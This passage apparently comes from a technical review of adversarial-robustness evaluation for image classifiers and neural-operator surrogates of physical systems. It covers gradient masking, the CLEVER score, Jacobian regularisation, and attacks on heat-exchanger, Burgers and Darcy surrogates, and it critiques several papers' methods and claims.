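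Column norms measured on the probabilities would make such a network look perfectly safe. Norms measured on the logits err in the other direction and are about 100 times too large in the example, because the whole scale of the logits has grown. The correct class's lead has grown by the same factor, so dividing it by the length of its gradient, as in the earlier formula for the distance to the decision boundary, cancels the change of scale.

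### The CLEVER score

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tries to account for slopes that change along the path. Its score, CLEVER, uses the steepest slope anywhere near an input. Suppose the correct class leads by h, and the slope of that lead never exceeds L within a given distance of the input. Then no perturbation shorter than h/L can change the label, as long as h/L is within that distance.

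Finding the true maximum slope is hard, so CLEVER estimates it. It samples batches of random points around the input, records the steepest slope in each batch, and fits a distribution from extreme value theory to these maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution serves as L. Because L is estimated from a sample, the resulting safe distance is not guaranteed.

Ordinary attacks overestimate the perturbation needed to fool a model when they search badly. CLEVER was supposed to err in the safe direction, by underestimating it. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) argued that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate it too.

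In the rounding program, every slope that the method samples is zero, so the estimated L is zero and the safe distance appears unlimited, but a small step can still cross a jump. Smooth models can cause the same error if their steep region is small. If that region fills one millionth of the space around the input, half a million random samples have a 61% chance of missing it. The extreme-value fit can't correct for this, since the slopes elsewhere carry no information about the steep region.

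The CLEVER team later extended the score to networks with steps such as rounding. The extension replaces these steps with a differentiable function when computing gradients, but the analyst first has to notice that they interfere with the gradients.

### What evaluation practice followed

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Their new attacks completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

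Their paper also lists symptoms that an evaluator can check for without knowing the cause:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds successful perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some inputs.

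A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, and a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If a white-box attack succeeds less often than a black-box attack, or if success falls as the budget grows, this indicates that the search missed perturbations that work. The absence of these symptoms is weaker evidence that the search was thorough, because every attack in the comparison may have failed for the same reason.

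Evaluators now commonly run several different attacks and count an input as safe only if all of them fail. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, does this with two gradient attacks that adjust their step sizes automatically, a third gradient attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the Square Attack, which changes random square patches and needs no gradients.

### Training for a small Jacobian

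Masking doesn't mean that every reduction in gradient size is an illusion. Jakubovitz and Giryes, in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, gave a reason to expect a real benefit. They derived a lower limit on d*, the first-order estimate of the shortest L2 perturbation that changes the label:

d* ≥ (smallest lead of the correct class's logit) / (√2 · ‖s‖₂)

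Here ‖s‖₂ is the Euclidean norm of the sensitivity profile, which equals the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The √2 appears because the attacker changes the difference between two logits, and the gradient of that difference has norm at most √2‖s‖₂.

After ordinary training, the networks were trained further with a penalty on this length. The table gives the average length on MNIST images before and after the DeepFool attack moved each image to a decision boundary.

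| Training | Original images | Altered images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.188 | 34% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.141 | 0.143 | 1% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.0315 | 0.055 | 75% |
| Both | 0.0301 | 0.0545 | 81% |

The penalty cut the length by a factor of 4.4 on the original images and 3.4 on the altered ones. Most of the reduction therefore remained along the attacker's path, but a profile measured only at the original images would overstate the reduction there. Training on adversarial examples reduced the length only on the altered images.

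Jakubovitz and Giryes found that their penalty protected networks better than competing methods against DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, and about as well against the saliency map attack. All three attacks use derivatives, so these results alone can't rule out masking.

Scaling down the logits also shrinks the Jacobian without making the model harder to attack. Dividing every logit by 4.4 divides the profile length by 4.4 but moves no decision boundaries. The lead in the bound shrinks by the same factor, so the estimated distance stays the same. The training loss decreases as leads grow, which discourages this scaling but may not prevent it completely. Anyone reporting a smaller Jacobian should therefore report the leads as well.

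Hoffman and colleagues cut the Jacobian norm of an MNIST network much further, with almost no effect on accuracy.

| Training | Test accuracy | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 99.2% | 4.6 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |

Networks trained with the Jacobian penalty withstood random noise, PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack better than the others. The result against Carlini and Wagner's attack is the most persuasive, because that attack was designed to get past a saturated softmax and estimates the distance to the decision boundary in input units. Shrinking the logits alone therefore wouldn't improve a network's result.

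The two studies' norms aren't comparable. Hoffman and colleagues' regularised network has a norm of 1.1, eight times that of Jakubovitz and Giryes' undefended one, although both classify MNIST digits. Differences in how inputs and outputs are scaled can easily cause such a gap. A norm is useful for comparing networks only when they have the same scaling and similar leads.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann argue that penalties based on a single gradient step need not stop an iterative attack. Their comparison of iterative attacks with the power method helps explain why. Take this Jacobian, and suppose the loss initially depends only on output 1:

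| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 5 |

The first gradient is (0.1, 0.1), with a length of only 0.14, so a penalty on it would be small. But a step in that direction moves output 2 about 25 times as far as output 1. If the attacker maximises the total output change, the next gradient in an iterative attack points almost entirely along input 2, where the slope is 5, and so exposes a weakness that was barely visible in the first gradient.

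This argument applies less to a penalty on the full Jacobian, which includes every output and so would penalise the 5 directly. That penalty still can't control the slope between the training points, which is where an iterative attacker goes.

### A classifier trained by reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026), Zou, Zhao and colleagues show how misleading one gradient attack can still be. They trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network picks a label, half the time completely at random, and receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct. They compared these classifiers with ordinary ones of the same design.

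On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained by reinforcement learning kept 55.77% accuracy under L2 PGD with a budget of 7, compared with 5.00% for the ordinary network. Their accuracy on unaltered images was similar, at 88.50% and 90.74% respectively. The advantage nearly disappeared under L∞ PGD.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by up to 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of at most √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. An attacker with an L2 budget of 2 can therefore use every perturbation available to an attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Likewise, an L2 budget of 3.5 includes every perturbation allowed by an L∞ budget of 16/255.

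| Attack | Budget | Longest possible L2 change | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD | 2 | 2 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| L∞ PGD | 8/255 | 1.74 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| L2 PGD | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |
| L∞ PGD | 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.29% | 4.18% |

If all four rows describe the same two trained networks, the reinforcement-learning network's true accuracy under an L2 budget of 3.5 is at most 4.18%. Its measured accuracy under the L2 attack was 65.52%, so the attack missed successful perturbations for over 60% of the test images. The headline figure of 55.77% comes from a larger budget and is also too high.

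Other tests also show that the network trained with reinforcement learning can be attacked. Perturbations designed against the ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 8.29%, far lower than a direct L2 attack did. The two networks' accuracies were 15.42% and 16.71% under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, and 11.6% and 11.96% after the Square Attack. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial perturbations harder to find but does not remove them.

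They attribute this to smaller and less stable gradients. During an attack on the ordinary network, consecutive gradients had a cosine of about 0.8, so successive steps pointed in similar directions. For the reinforcement-learning network the cosine was around −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. With steps of 0.3, an attack moving in a straight line would use up a budget of 7 in 24 steps. If the step directions were unrelated, an attack would typically be only 0.3 × √250, or about 4.7, from its starting point after 250 steps.

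Gradient size is a weaker explanation. The L2 attack divides each gradient by its own length, so a small gradient produces as long a step as a large one. Zou and colleagues prove that the loss can grow by at most the step size times the sum of the gradient lengths, plus a term for curvature. With a step size of 0.3 and 250 gradients of length about 0.1, that limit is 7.5 before curvature. With ten classes, any loss above 2.3 guarantees a wrong label, so the limit doesn't rule out a successful attack.

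Saturation may be part of the cause. The reinforcement-learning network trained for 2,000 epochs and the ordinary one for 100, so the former may have become so confident on many images that its loss gradient was almost zero. An L2 attack divides the gradient by its length, but attack software often sets a minimum for that divisor, which would make the steps negligible when the gradient is tiny. An L∞ attack uses only the sign of each entry, so tiny gradients don't shrink its steps. Saturation would also explain why raising the L2 budget from 0.5 to 2 lowered accuracy by only about two points. Repeating the L2 attack on differences between logits would test this explanation.

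The average loss gradient on unaltered images had a length of 2.16 for the ordinary network and 1.95 for the other, a difference of 10%, while the L2 attack suggested an elevenfold difference in accuracy. In this case the gradient length was a more accurate guide to how the two networks compared than the failed attack.

The gain from combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training looks more genuine. Under L∞ PGD at 8/255, the network trained with both kept 38.49% accuracy, compared with 25.08% for adversarial training alone. After the Square Attack, the accuracies were 32.41% and 19.55%. Longer training could account for some of this gain, because the number of epochs differed here too.

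### PGD on the heat-exchanger surrogates

Roy and colleagues compared PGD with their evolutionary search on the four heat-exchanger surrogates. PGD ran for 100 steps with random restarts. Every percentage they report is even, which fits a sample of 50 test cases, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Surrogate | Search | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
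| POD-DeepONet | PGD | 6% | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| | Evolutionary | 34% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| S-DeepONet | PGD | 8% | 6% | 22% | 44% |
| | Evolutionary | 26% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| MIMONet | PGD | 0% | 10% | 10% | 36% |
| | Evolutionary | 12% | 16% | 30% | 36% |
| NOMAD | PGD | 16% | 30% | 44% | 82% |
| | Evolutionary | 12% | 22% | 50% | 66% |

On POD-DeepONet, PGD shows two of the symptoms of gradient masking. It does much worse than a black-box search, and its success rate falls from 6% with one input to 0% with three. That fall can't reflect the model's true vulnerability, since an attacker who controls three inputs can still choose to change only one.

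Random guessing also beat PGD. The table below compares the average output change from PGD with that from 50 random tries. The last column is calculated for a model in which only one input matters and the output changes by 13% per standard deviation, the sensitivity inferred earlier from the evolutionary attacks. The calculation assumes that the published random figure is the best of the 50 tries, averaged over test cases.

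| Inputs changed | PGD | 50 random tries | Calculated for one influential input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 14.6% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 18.1% | 19.4% |

Random search improves when each try includes more inputs, because the influential one is more likely to be among them. The close match supports the idea that POD-DeepONet has a single weak point and shows that PGD failed to exploit it.

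Roy and colleagues blame flat gradients caused by the model's low-rank output. They also mention gradients that are constant over whole regions, saturation, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) left on during the attack. The low-rank output is an unlikely cause, since it preserves the length of every change. A constant gradient is no obstacle either, because a nonzero gradient that never changes is the easiest kind for PGD to follow.

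The attack's settings may be a better explanation. PGD used a step size of 0.01. If that is in standard deviations, 100 steps can move an input by at most one standard deviation, but a successful attack on POD-DeepONet needs a move of about 2.3 standard deviations. A random start can shorten the remaining distance, but not reliably. Moving the right input by one standard deviation would still change the output by about 13%, well above PGD's averages, so PGD probably also moved the wrong inputs much of the time.

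The attacker's objective can also make the gradient small. The squared output change has zero gradient at the unperturbed input, just as squared error has zero gradient at a perfect prediction. Random restarts avoid this exact point, but the gradient is still small nearby.

The evolutionary search wasn't always better than PGD, which succeeded more often on NOMAD with one, three and ten inputs. With ten inputs, PGD succeeded in 82% of the 50 cases and the evolutionary search in 66%, so the evolutionary search missed at least eight possible attacks. On three of the surrogates, PGD took about 4 seconds per attack, compared with 30 seconds to 5 minutes for the evolutionary search, so it could have run many more steps in the same time.

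### Whether the profile survives a failed attack

A failed PGD attack doesn't by itself invalidate a profile computed from the same network. Short steps or a poorly chosen objective affect the search but don't change the column norms. A faulty derivative calculation, or dropout left active while measuring the profile, would affect both the search and the norms.

The gradient-free results for POD-DeepONet support the main feature of its profile. Altering heat-flux readings as well as an inlet value did little more damage than altering the inlet value alone, even though the search could move some readings by up to three standard deviations. If changing a single reading could reach a steep region, the attacks would probably have found it. The low sensitivity indicated by the near-zero column norms therefore seems to hold for large changes in those readings as well as tiny ones.

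On S-DeepONet, PGD reached 6% with three inputs, while the search reached 94% using the readings with the largest column norms. The model's gradients evidently contained the information the attacker needed, although PGD failed to use it. The column norms and the search agree less closely for MIMONet and NOMAD, and none of these results confirms the scale of the norms or the order of the less sensitive inputs.

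Roy and colleagues also state that the relative linearisation error is below 8% for all four surrogates at perturbations of one standard deviation, but they show no measurements. Their attacks can move some readings by three standard deviations. When curvature is the main source of error, the absolute error grows with the square of the step and the predicted change grows in proportion to the step, so the relative error also grows in proportion to the step. An error of 8% at one standard deviation would then become about 24% at three, and more if the path crosses a sharp bend.

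### Checks before relying on a profile

An analyst can measure the linearisation error at the perturbations that attacks actually find:

relative error = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x) − Jδ‖₂ / ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂

For the sigmoid with a full step, this gives 99.9%. The calculation needs only the two outputs and one forward-mode pass for Jδ, so it takes little compute. Random perturbations are a poor substitute for attacks here because they may never reach the steep region. An attacker can choose among inputs, so the worst cases need reporting as well as the average.

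A finite-difference profile at the attacker's step size gives a more direct answer. For input i and permitted displacement Δ_i, the analyst computes

s_i(Δ_i) = ‖f(x + Δ_i e_i) − f(x)‖₂ / Δ_i

where e_i changes only input i by one unit. Trying both directions for 102 inputs takes 205 model runs, or about 0.4 seconds for a surrogate that takes 2 milliseconds per run. Where this profile differs sharply from the derivative-based one, the finite-difference version is the better guide to a one-input attack of that size.

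For surrogates this small, the analyst can also try 20 values across each input's permitted range. This takes 2,041 runs and about 4 seconds per test case, and it nearly solves the one-input attack without derivatives or an evolutionary search. It can miss a narrow spike between the tested values or inputs that matter only in combination.

Running PGD from several starting points helps with flat and rippled regions. The analyst can choose random points within the attacker's budget, recompute the profile at each, and start PGD there. PGD can also start from a perturbation found by a gradient-free search. If it improves that perturbation immediately, the gradients there are useful and the problem was reaching that region. The analyst should also repeat PGD with more steps and a larger step size, especially if the original settings couldn't cover the permitted range.

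The gradient-free search should use the same inputs, ranges and success threshold as PGD, and each test case should count as vulnerable if either method succeeds. The analyst can then remove any changes that contribute nothing to the search's attack and compare the remaining changed inputs with the profile. If one of these inputs has a near-zero column norm and undoing its change makes the attack fail, the profile has missed a weakness at that step size.

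## Large output changes that are not errors, and errors without high sensitivity

Column norms measure how far a model's output moves. Whether the new output is wrong also depends on how close the old output was to being wrong and whether the right answer changed too.

### The distance to a changed label

Suppose a classifier's logit for the correct class leads a rival's by h, and let g be the gradient of that lead with respect to the inputs. To first order, a perturbation δ can reduce the lead by at most ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the earlier formula for the shortest L2 perturbation that removes the lead extends to any Lp budget:

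distance = h / ‖g‖_q

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker's perturbation. It is the largest absolute entry of g for an L1 budget, the Euclidean length of g for L2, and the sum of the absolute entries of g for L∞.

| Classifier | Lead | Dual norm of the gradient | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Classifier A is eight times as sensitive as B, but an attacker needs a perturbation two and a half times as large to fool A. Sensitivity can also fail to predict vulnerability within a single model. A linear classifier has the same Jacobian everywhere, so every input point has the same sensitivity profile and the same d_eff. Yet a tiny perturbation can change the classification of a point near the decision boundary, while a distant point may require a larger perturbation than the attacker can make.

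With several rival classes, the analyst computes the distance to each and takes the smallest. The runner-up isn't always the nearest. A rival that trails by 1 with a gradient norm of 1 is at distance 1, but one that trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 10 is at distance 0.2.

Column norms do give a one-sided check for sparse attacks. Entry i of g is the difference between two entries of the logit Jacobian's i-th column, so its absolute value is at most √2 · s_i. If h is the smallest lead over any rival and

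√2 · ε · (sum of the k largest column norms) < h

then, to first order, no attack that moves k inputs by up to ε each can change the label. If the left side is larger than h, the check is inconclusive, because the columns may raise both logits together.

For a regression model, the user's error tolerance takes the place of the lead. Suppose the correct output is 10 and the user accepts errors of up to 3. If a surrogate outputs 10 and has a slope of 4, an attacker must change the input by 0.75 to reach that limit. If it outputs 12.8 and has a slope of 1, a change of only 0.2 is enough. This assumes that the correct output stays at 10 while the input changes, and for many input changes it doesn't.

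### Falsified readings and real changes

Roy and colleagues assume that the attacker corrupts sensor readings on their way to the surrogate, while the heat exchanger itself is unaffected. If fluid enters at 4.1 m/s and the attacker reports 4.77 m/s, the correct output is still the flow at 4.1 m/s, so any change in the output is an error. A perfect simulator would make the same error, because it would compute the flow at 4.77 m/s.

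If the fluid really speeds up to 4.77 m/s, the output should change, and a surrogate whose output stayed the same would be wrong.

In *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, Sun distinguishes three quantities that an attack on a surrogate can maximise. Each compares the surrogate's output at the altered input with a different reference.

| Quantity | Compared with | Value for a perfect surrogate |
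|---|---|---|
| Output change | The surrogate's output at the original input | Can be large |
| Error under a falsified reading | The simulator's output at the original input | Can be large |
| Tracking error | The simulator's output at the altered input | Zero |

Sun argues that tracking error is the right test of a surrogate because a surrogate is meant to reproduce the simulator. That is true in a design study, where engineers choose the inputs, but when a sensor has been tampered with, the second quantity measures the harm.

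The heat-exchanger attacks maximised the output change. When a surrogate is accurate at the original input, that change nearly equals the error under a falsified reading. The published success rates are therefore a fair measure of what tampering could do, but much weaker evidence that the surrogates are defective.

A rough calculation suggests that much of the change in MIMONet's output could be correct physics. On three of the four surrogates, every successful one-input attack altered the inlet speed or the inlet temperature. These attacks needed large changes, which for the speed means roughly 12% to 19%. In a channel of fixed shape, velocities should rise roughly in proportion to the inlet speed. Successful one-input attacks on MIMONet changed the two velocity components across the channel by 17% and 15%, and the component along it by 35%. If the attacks altered the speed, proportional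 scaling could account for all of the change across the channel and about half of the change along it. Rerunning the simulation at the altered inputs would show how much of the change was correct, but Roy and colleagues didn't do this.

In their follow-up on Burgers' equation, Roy and colleagues did rerun the simulator and measure tracking error. But they describe the perturbations as sensor noise or calibration drift, which leave the physical state unchanged. They reconcile this description with the rerun by arguing that the equation is well-posed, so a small change in the input moves the true solution only slightly.

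Well-posedness guarantees that the change in the solution shrinks to zero as the perturbation does, but not that a perturbation of a given size causes a small change. The perturbations here were bumps up to 0.3 high, or 30% to 60% of the typical peak of the starting curve. At the viscosity used, diffusion alone would leave such a bump with about 74% of its height at the end of the simulated period, so the true solution should change noticeably.

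As a defence, training on recomputed solutions removes the surrogate's own errors but does not protect against tampering. The best network in the follow-up had a tracking error of 0.83% under attack, so given a false reading, it would output almost exactly the right solution for that reading, which is the wrong answer for the real system.

### The theorem that accuracy implies vulnerability

Roy and colleagues also offer a proof that accurate surrogates must be vulnerable, and conclude that the weaknesses they found are an intrinsic result of faithful approximation. Let G be the true system, f the surrogate and a the surrogate's accuracy. The theorem has four premises:

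1. G responds more to some inputs than to others. The ratio of its largest column norm to its smallest is at least some number above 1.
2. Near the input point, the outputs of f and G differ by at most a in length.
3. The Jacobians of f and G differ by at most La, for some constant L, in the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).
4. The attacker may move at least one input by a fixed amount ε.

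The conclusion is that some permitted perturbation satisfies

output change ≥ ε · s_max(G) − εLa − a term of order ε²

where s_max(G) is the largest column norm of the true system.

The difference between corresponding columns of two Jacobians can't exceed the difference between the whole matrices, so each column norm of the surrogate f is within La of the corresponding norm of the system G. The surrogate's norm for the system's most influential input is therefore at least s_max(G) − La. Ignoring curvature, moving that input by ε changes the surrogate's output by at least ε times this amount.

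If s_max(G) = 10, ε = 0.1, L = 5 and a = 0.01, then, ignoring curvature, the output changes by at least 0.995, about 100 times the surrogate's error. If training reduces a to 0.0001, the output changes by at least 0.99995, about 10,000 times the error. The ratio grows almost entirely because the error shrinks, since the attack barely changes. Roy and colleagues describe this growth as a diverging gap.

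The inequality is correct, but it concerns the output change. Premise 2 already limits the tracking error, because f and G differ by at most a at any altered input in the same neighbourhood. So the premises that force a large output change also guarantee that the surrogate is nearly right for such an input. The theorem applies equally to the true system, with a = 0.

Premise 1 is unnecessary because the argument needs only one input with a nonzero effect. A system with equal column norms therefore satisfies the same inequality, so the theorem has no bearing on concentration or d_eff.

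Premise 3 is the most demanding. Roy and colleagues assume accurate derivatives, though they acknowledge that accurate outputs don't imply them. For instance, an error of 0.01 sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01 but changes the slope by up to 10.

The four heat-exchanger surrogates give a reason to doubt this premise. Their test errors are all close to 1.5%, but their d_eff values run from 1.02 to 32. If all four matched the derivatives of the same heat exchanger, their sensitivity profiles would agree, and attacks would transfer easily between them. S-DeepONet's concentrated sensitivity to the last three heat-flux readings doesn't appear in the other models. It is probably a property of that network rather than of the heat exchanger, which would make it a flaw that the theorem doesn't justify.

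The surrogate's Jacobian is the sum of the true system's Jacobian and the surrogate's error in estimating it. Because of the first part, a false reading can produce a wrong output, but any correct model would share that weakness. The second part causes errors even when every reading is true.

Roy and colleagues list only four defences: tighter limits on the inputs, output projection, regularising the sensitivity, and accepting lower accuracy. Making a surrogate less sensitive than the true system reduces the error from false readings but adds error when the input really changes. Suppose the true slope is 10 and the surrogate's is 5. A reading that is falsely high by 1 causes an error of 5, compared with 10 for a surrogate with the correct slope, but a real increase of 1 also causes an error of 5, compared with 0. Roy and colleagues don't list checking the reading against a second sensor,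 which would not add this error.

### The Jacobian-error metric

Sun differentiates the gap between surrogate and simulator. Let e = f(x) − G(x) be the current error, a vector with one entry per output, and let J_E be the Jacobian of f minus the Jacobian of G. The gradient of ½‖e‖² with respect to the inputs is J_Eᵀe, and its length is the Jacobian-error metric:

metric = ‖J_Eᵀe‖₂

For a small L2 budget ε, the greatest rise in ½‖e‖² is ε times this metric. The operator norm of J_E, its largest singular value, measures how far the error vector can move, whether or not the movement makes it longer.

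The operator norm and the metric can point to different inputs to attack. Suppose a surrogate with two outputs has a current error of (0, 0.2). Moving input 1 shifts the error in output 1 at a rate of 5, and moving input 2 shifts the error in output 2 at a rate of 1. The operator norm is 5 and points to input 1, but the metric is 0.2 and points to input 2 because output 1 currently has no error to enlarge.

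| Input moved | Rise in ½‖e‖², step of 0.01 | Rise in ½‖e‖², step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.00205 | 0.025 |

Ranking the two inputs by the metric identifies the worse one for steps below about 0.017, and ranking them by operator norm identifies it for larger steps. Because the metric is the gradient of a squared error, it is also zero wherever the surrogate is exactly right.

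Sun tested both measures on Fourier neural operators, another family of surrogates, trained on three standard problems. The first was Burgers' equation, with a starting velocity at 1,024 points. The second was Darcy flow, the seepage of fluid through a porous material. Its input is a map of cells, each with a permeability of 3 or 12, and the attacker switches up to K cells to the other value. The third was a swirling two-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations.

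Sun attacked one Burgers surrogate from 50 starting inputs with two aims. The final tracking error depended heavily on the aim.

| L2 budget | Attack maximises output change | Attack maximises tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.131 |
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.279 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.726 |

Attacks that tried to maximize the change in output found no larger tracking errors when the budget grew eightfold. They presumably chose perturbations that also strongly affect the simulator. Roy and colleagues' heat exchanger search had the same aim, so it may have missed the surrogates' worst errors.

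The next table gives the correlation between each local measure and the rise in squared error caused by an attack on the tracking error. "Surrogate only" is the largest singular value of the surrogate's own Jacobian.

| Problem | Budget | Surrogate only | Operator norm of J_E | Jacobian-error metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.005 | −0.27 | 0.96 | 0.997 |
| Burgers | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
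| Burgers | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Darcy | 2 flips | −0.34 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Darcy | 172 flips | −0.39 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Darcy | 1,722 flips | −0.42 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Navier–Stokes | 16 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Navier–Stokes | 32 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Navier–Stokes | 64 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The Burgers figures pool six trained surrogates with 25 inputs each, and the Darcy figures pool eight with 21 each. Both use logarithms. The Navier–Stokes figures use raw values for 20 inputs to a single surrogate.

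The near-perfect correlation on Burgers at the smallest budget is mostly a check on the arithmetic, because the metric equals the attack's effect per unit of budget as the budget approaches zero. The rise from −0.27 to 0.96 in the same row is more informative. Subtracting the simulator's Jacobian accounts for nearly all of that improvement, and weighting by the current error adds little. The weighting matters more on Darcy.

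On Navier–Stokes, the ranking reverses at the two larger budgets, where the surrogate's own sensitivity is the strongest of the three predictors and the metric is the weakest. As the two-input example shows, a larger step could cause this because the current error matters less once the perturbation has added a much larger one. The reversal could also be due to chance, since with 20 inputs a correlation of 0.63 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.84.

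Sun reports only the length of J_Eᵀe, but the individual entries would be useful against sparse attacks. To first order, an attacker who can move k inputs by up to ε each can raise ½‖e‖² by ε times the sum of the k largest absolute entries. Unlike column norms, which measure how strongly the surrogate responds to each input, these entries show where its response is wrong.

The metric takes little compute if the simulator supports differentiation, because it needs only one backward pass through both the surrogate and the simulator, but many simulators don't support it. Estimating the simulator's Jacobian for the heat exchanger by changing one input at a time would take 103 simulations, or three to six days for a single operating point.

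### Models that ignore inputs that matter

A model can also be wrong because it responds too little. Suppose the true system is x₁ + x₂ and the surrogate has learned only x₁. The column norm for input 2 is zero, and d_eff is 1. Tampering with the second sensor has no effect on the surrogate's output, which is an advantage. But if the second quantity really changes by 0.5, the surrogate is wrong by 0.5, and its sensitivity profile does not show this error.

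Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem in classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They used an invertible network, which keeps all the information about an image, and split its final values into the logits and the rest. They then combined one image's logits with another image's remaining values and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the first one's logits. They attributed the failure partly to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to classify an image but not for using all the relevant evidence.

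An attacker can cause an error by changing what an image shows without changing the classifier's answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altering handwritten digits until people read them as different digits, while keeping the changes within limits that robust classifiers were supposed to withstand. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images when each pixel changed by up to 0.4. On digits that the researchers had altered by hand within that limit, its labels agreed with people's only 12% of the time.

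The guarantee causes these errors. If a change of 0.3 is enough to turn an image of a 3 into an image of an 8, a classifier whose answer stays constant for every change up to 0.4 must be wrong about some of the images within that range. Its column norms could be zero throughout that region, so a defender who took low sensitivity as a sign of safety would rate it perfectly safe.

Sun's experiments include a similar case with surrogates for Burgers' equation. Two training methods added random perturbations to the starting velocities. One recomputed the solution for each perturbed input, while the other kept the original solution as the training target, which trains the surrogate to give the same output despite the perturbation.

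| Measurement on Burgers' equation | Solution recomputed | Old solution kept |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value of the surrogate's Jacobian (simulator: 3.76) | 3.57 | 3.18 |
| Overlap of the most sensitive direction with the simulator's (1 = identical) | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Jacobian-error metric | 0.37 | 4.79 |
| Rise in squared error under attack | 0.0080 | 0.0428 |
| Average error on 50 unfamiliar datasets | 4.4% | 16.2% |

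The surrogate trained on old solutions was the least sensitive of the six that Sun compared, but attacks degraded it the most. Its sensitivity was only 11% below that of the surrogate trained on recomputed solutions, so the size of its response is a poor indicator of the problem. The direction of its response differed more, because it had learned to respond to patterns other than those that matter physically.

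On Darcy flow, however, keeping the old solution gave slightly better results than recomputing it. Flipping a few scattered cells at random may barely change the flow, which would leave the old solution nearly correct.

The Darcy surrogates show the same mismatch between sensitivity and harm in another way. The original surrogate, before any training on perturbed inputs, was the least sensitive, with a largest singular value of 0.00125. The most sensitive, which Sun had trained on attacks against the tracking error, had a value of 0.00229. Yet attacks raised the original surrogate's squared error by 5.7 times as much as they raised that of the most sensitive one.

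The published figures are inconsistent, so the simulator's own value of 0.00338 can't be used to conclude that the original surrogate was too insensitive. The norm of a difference between two matrices can't be smaller than the difference between their norms, so the operator norm of J_E for the original surrogate should be at least 0.00213, but Sun reports 0.00127. For all seven Darcy surrogates, the reported norm of J_E is only 2% to 3% above that of the surrogate's own Jacobian, as though the simulator's derivatives had hardly entered the calculation or were on another scale. This inconsistency doesn't affect the ranking of the surrogates by their own sensitivity. It also may not affect the correlations in the earlier table, which come from later training checkpoints where the two norms behave differently.

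POD-DeepONet's near-zero column norms for the heat-flux readings could reflect excessive invariance, or they could be correct, because the model's outputs are pressure and velocity, which may depend very little on the heating. Two simulations with the same inlet conditions and different heating curves would show which is true and would take about three hours at most.
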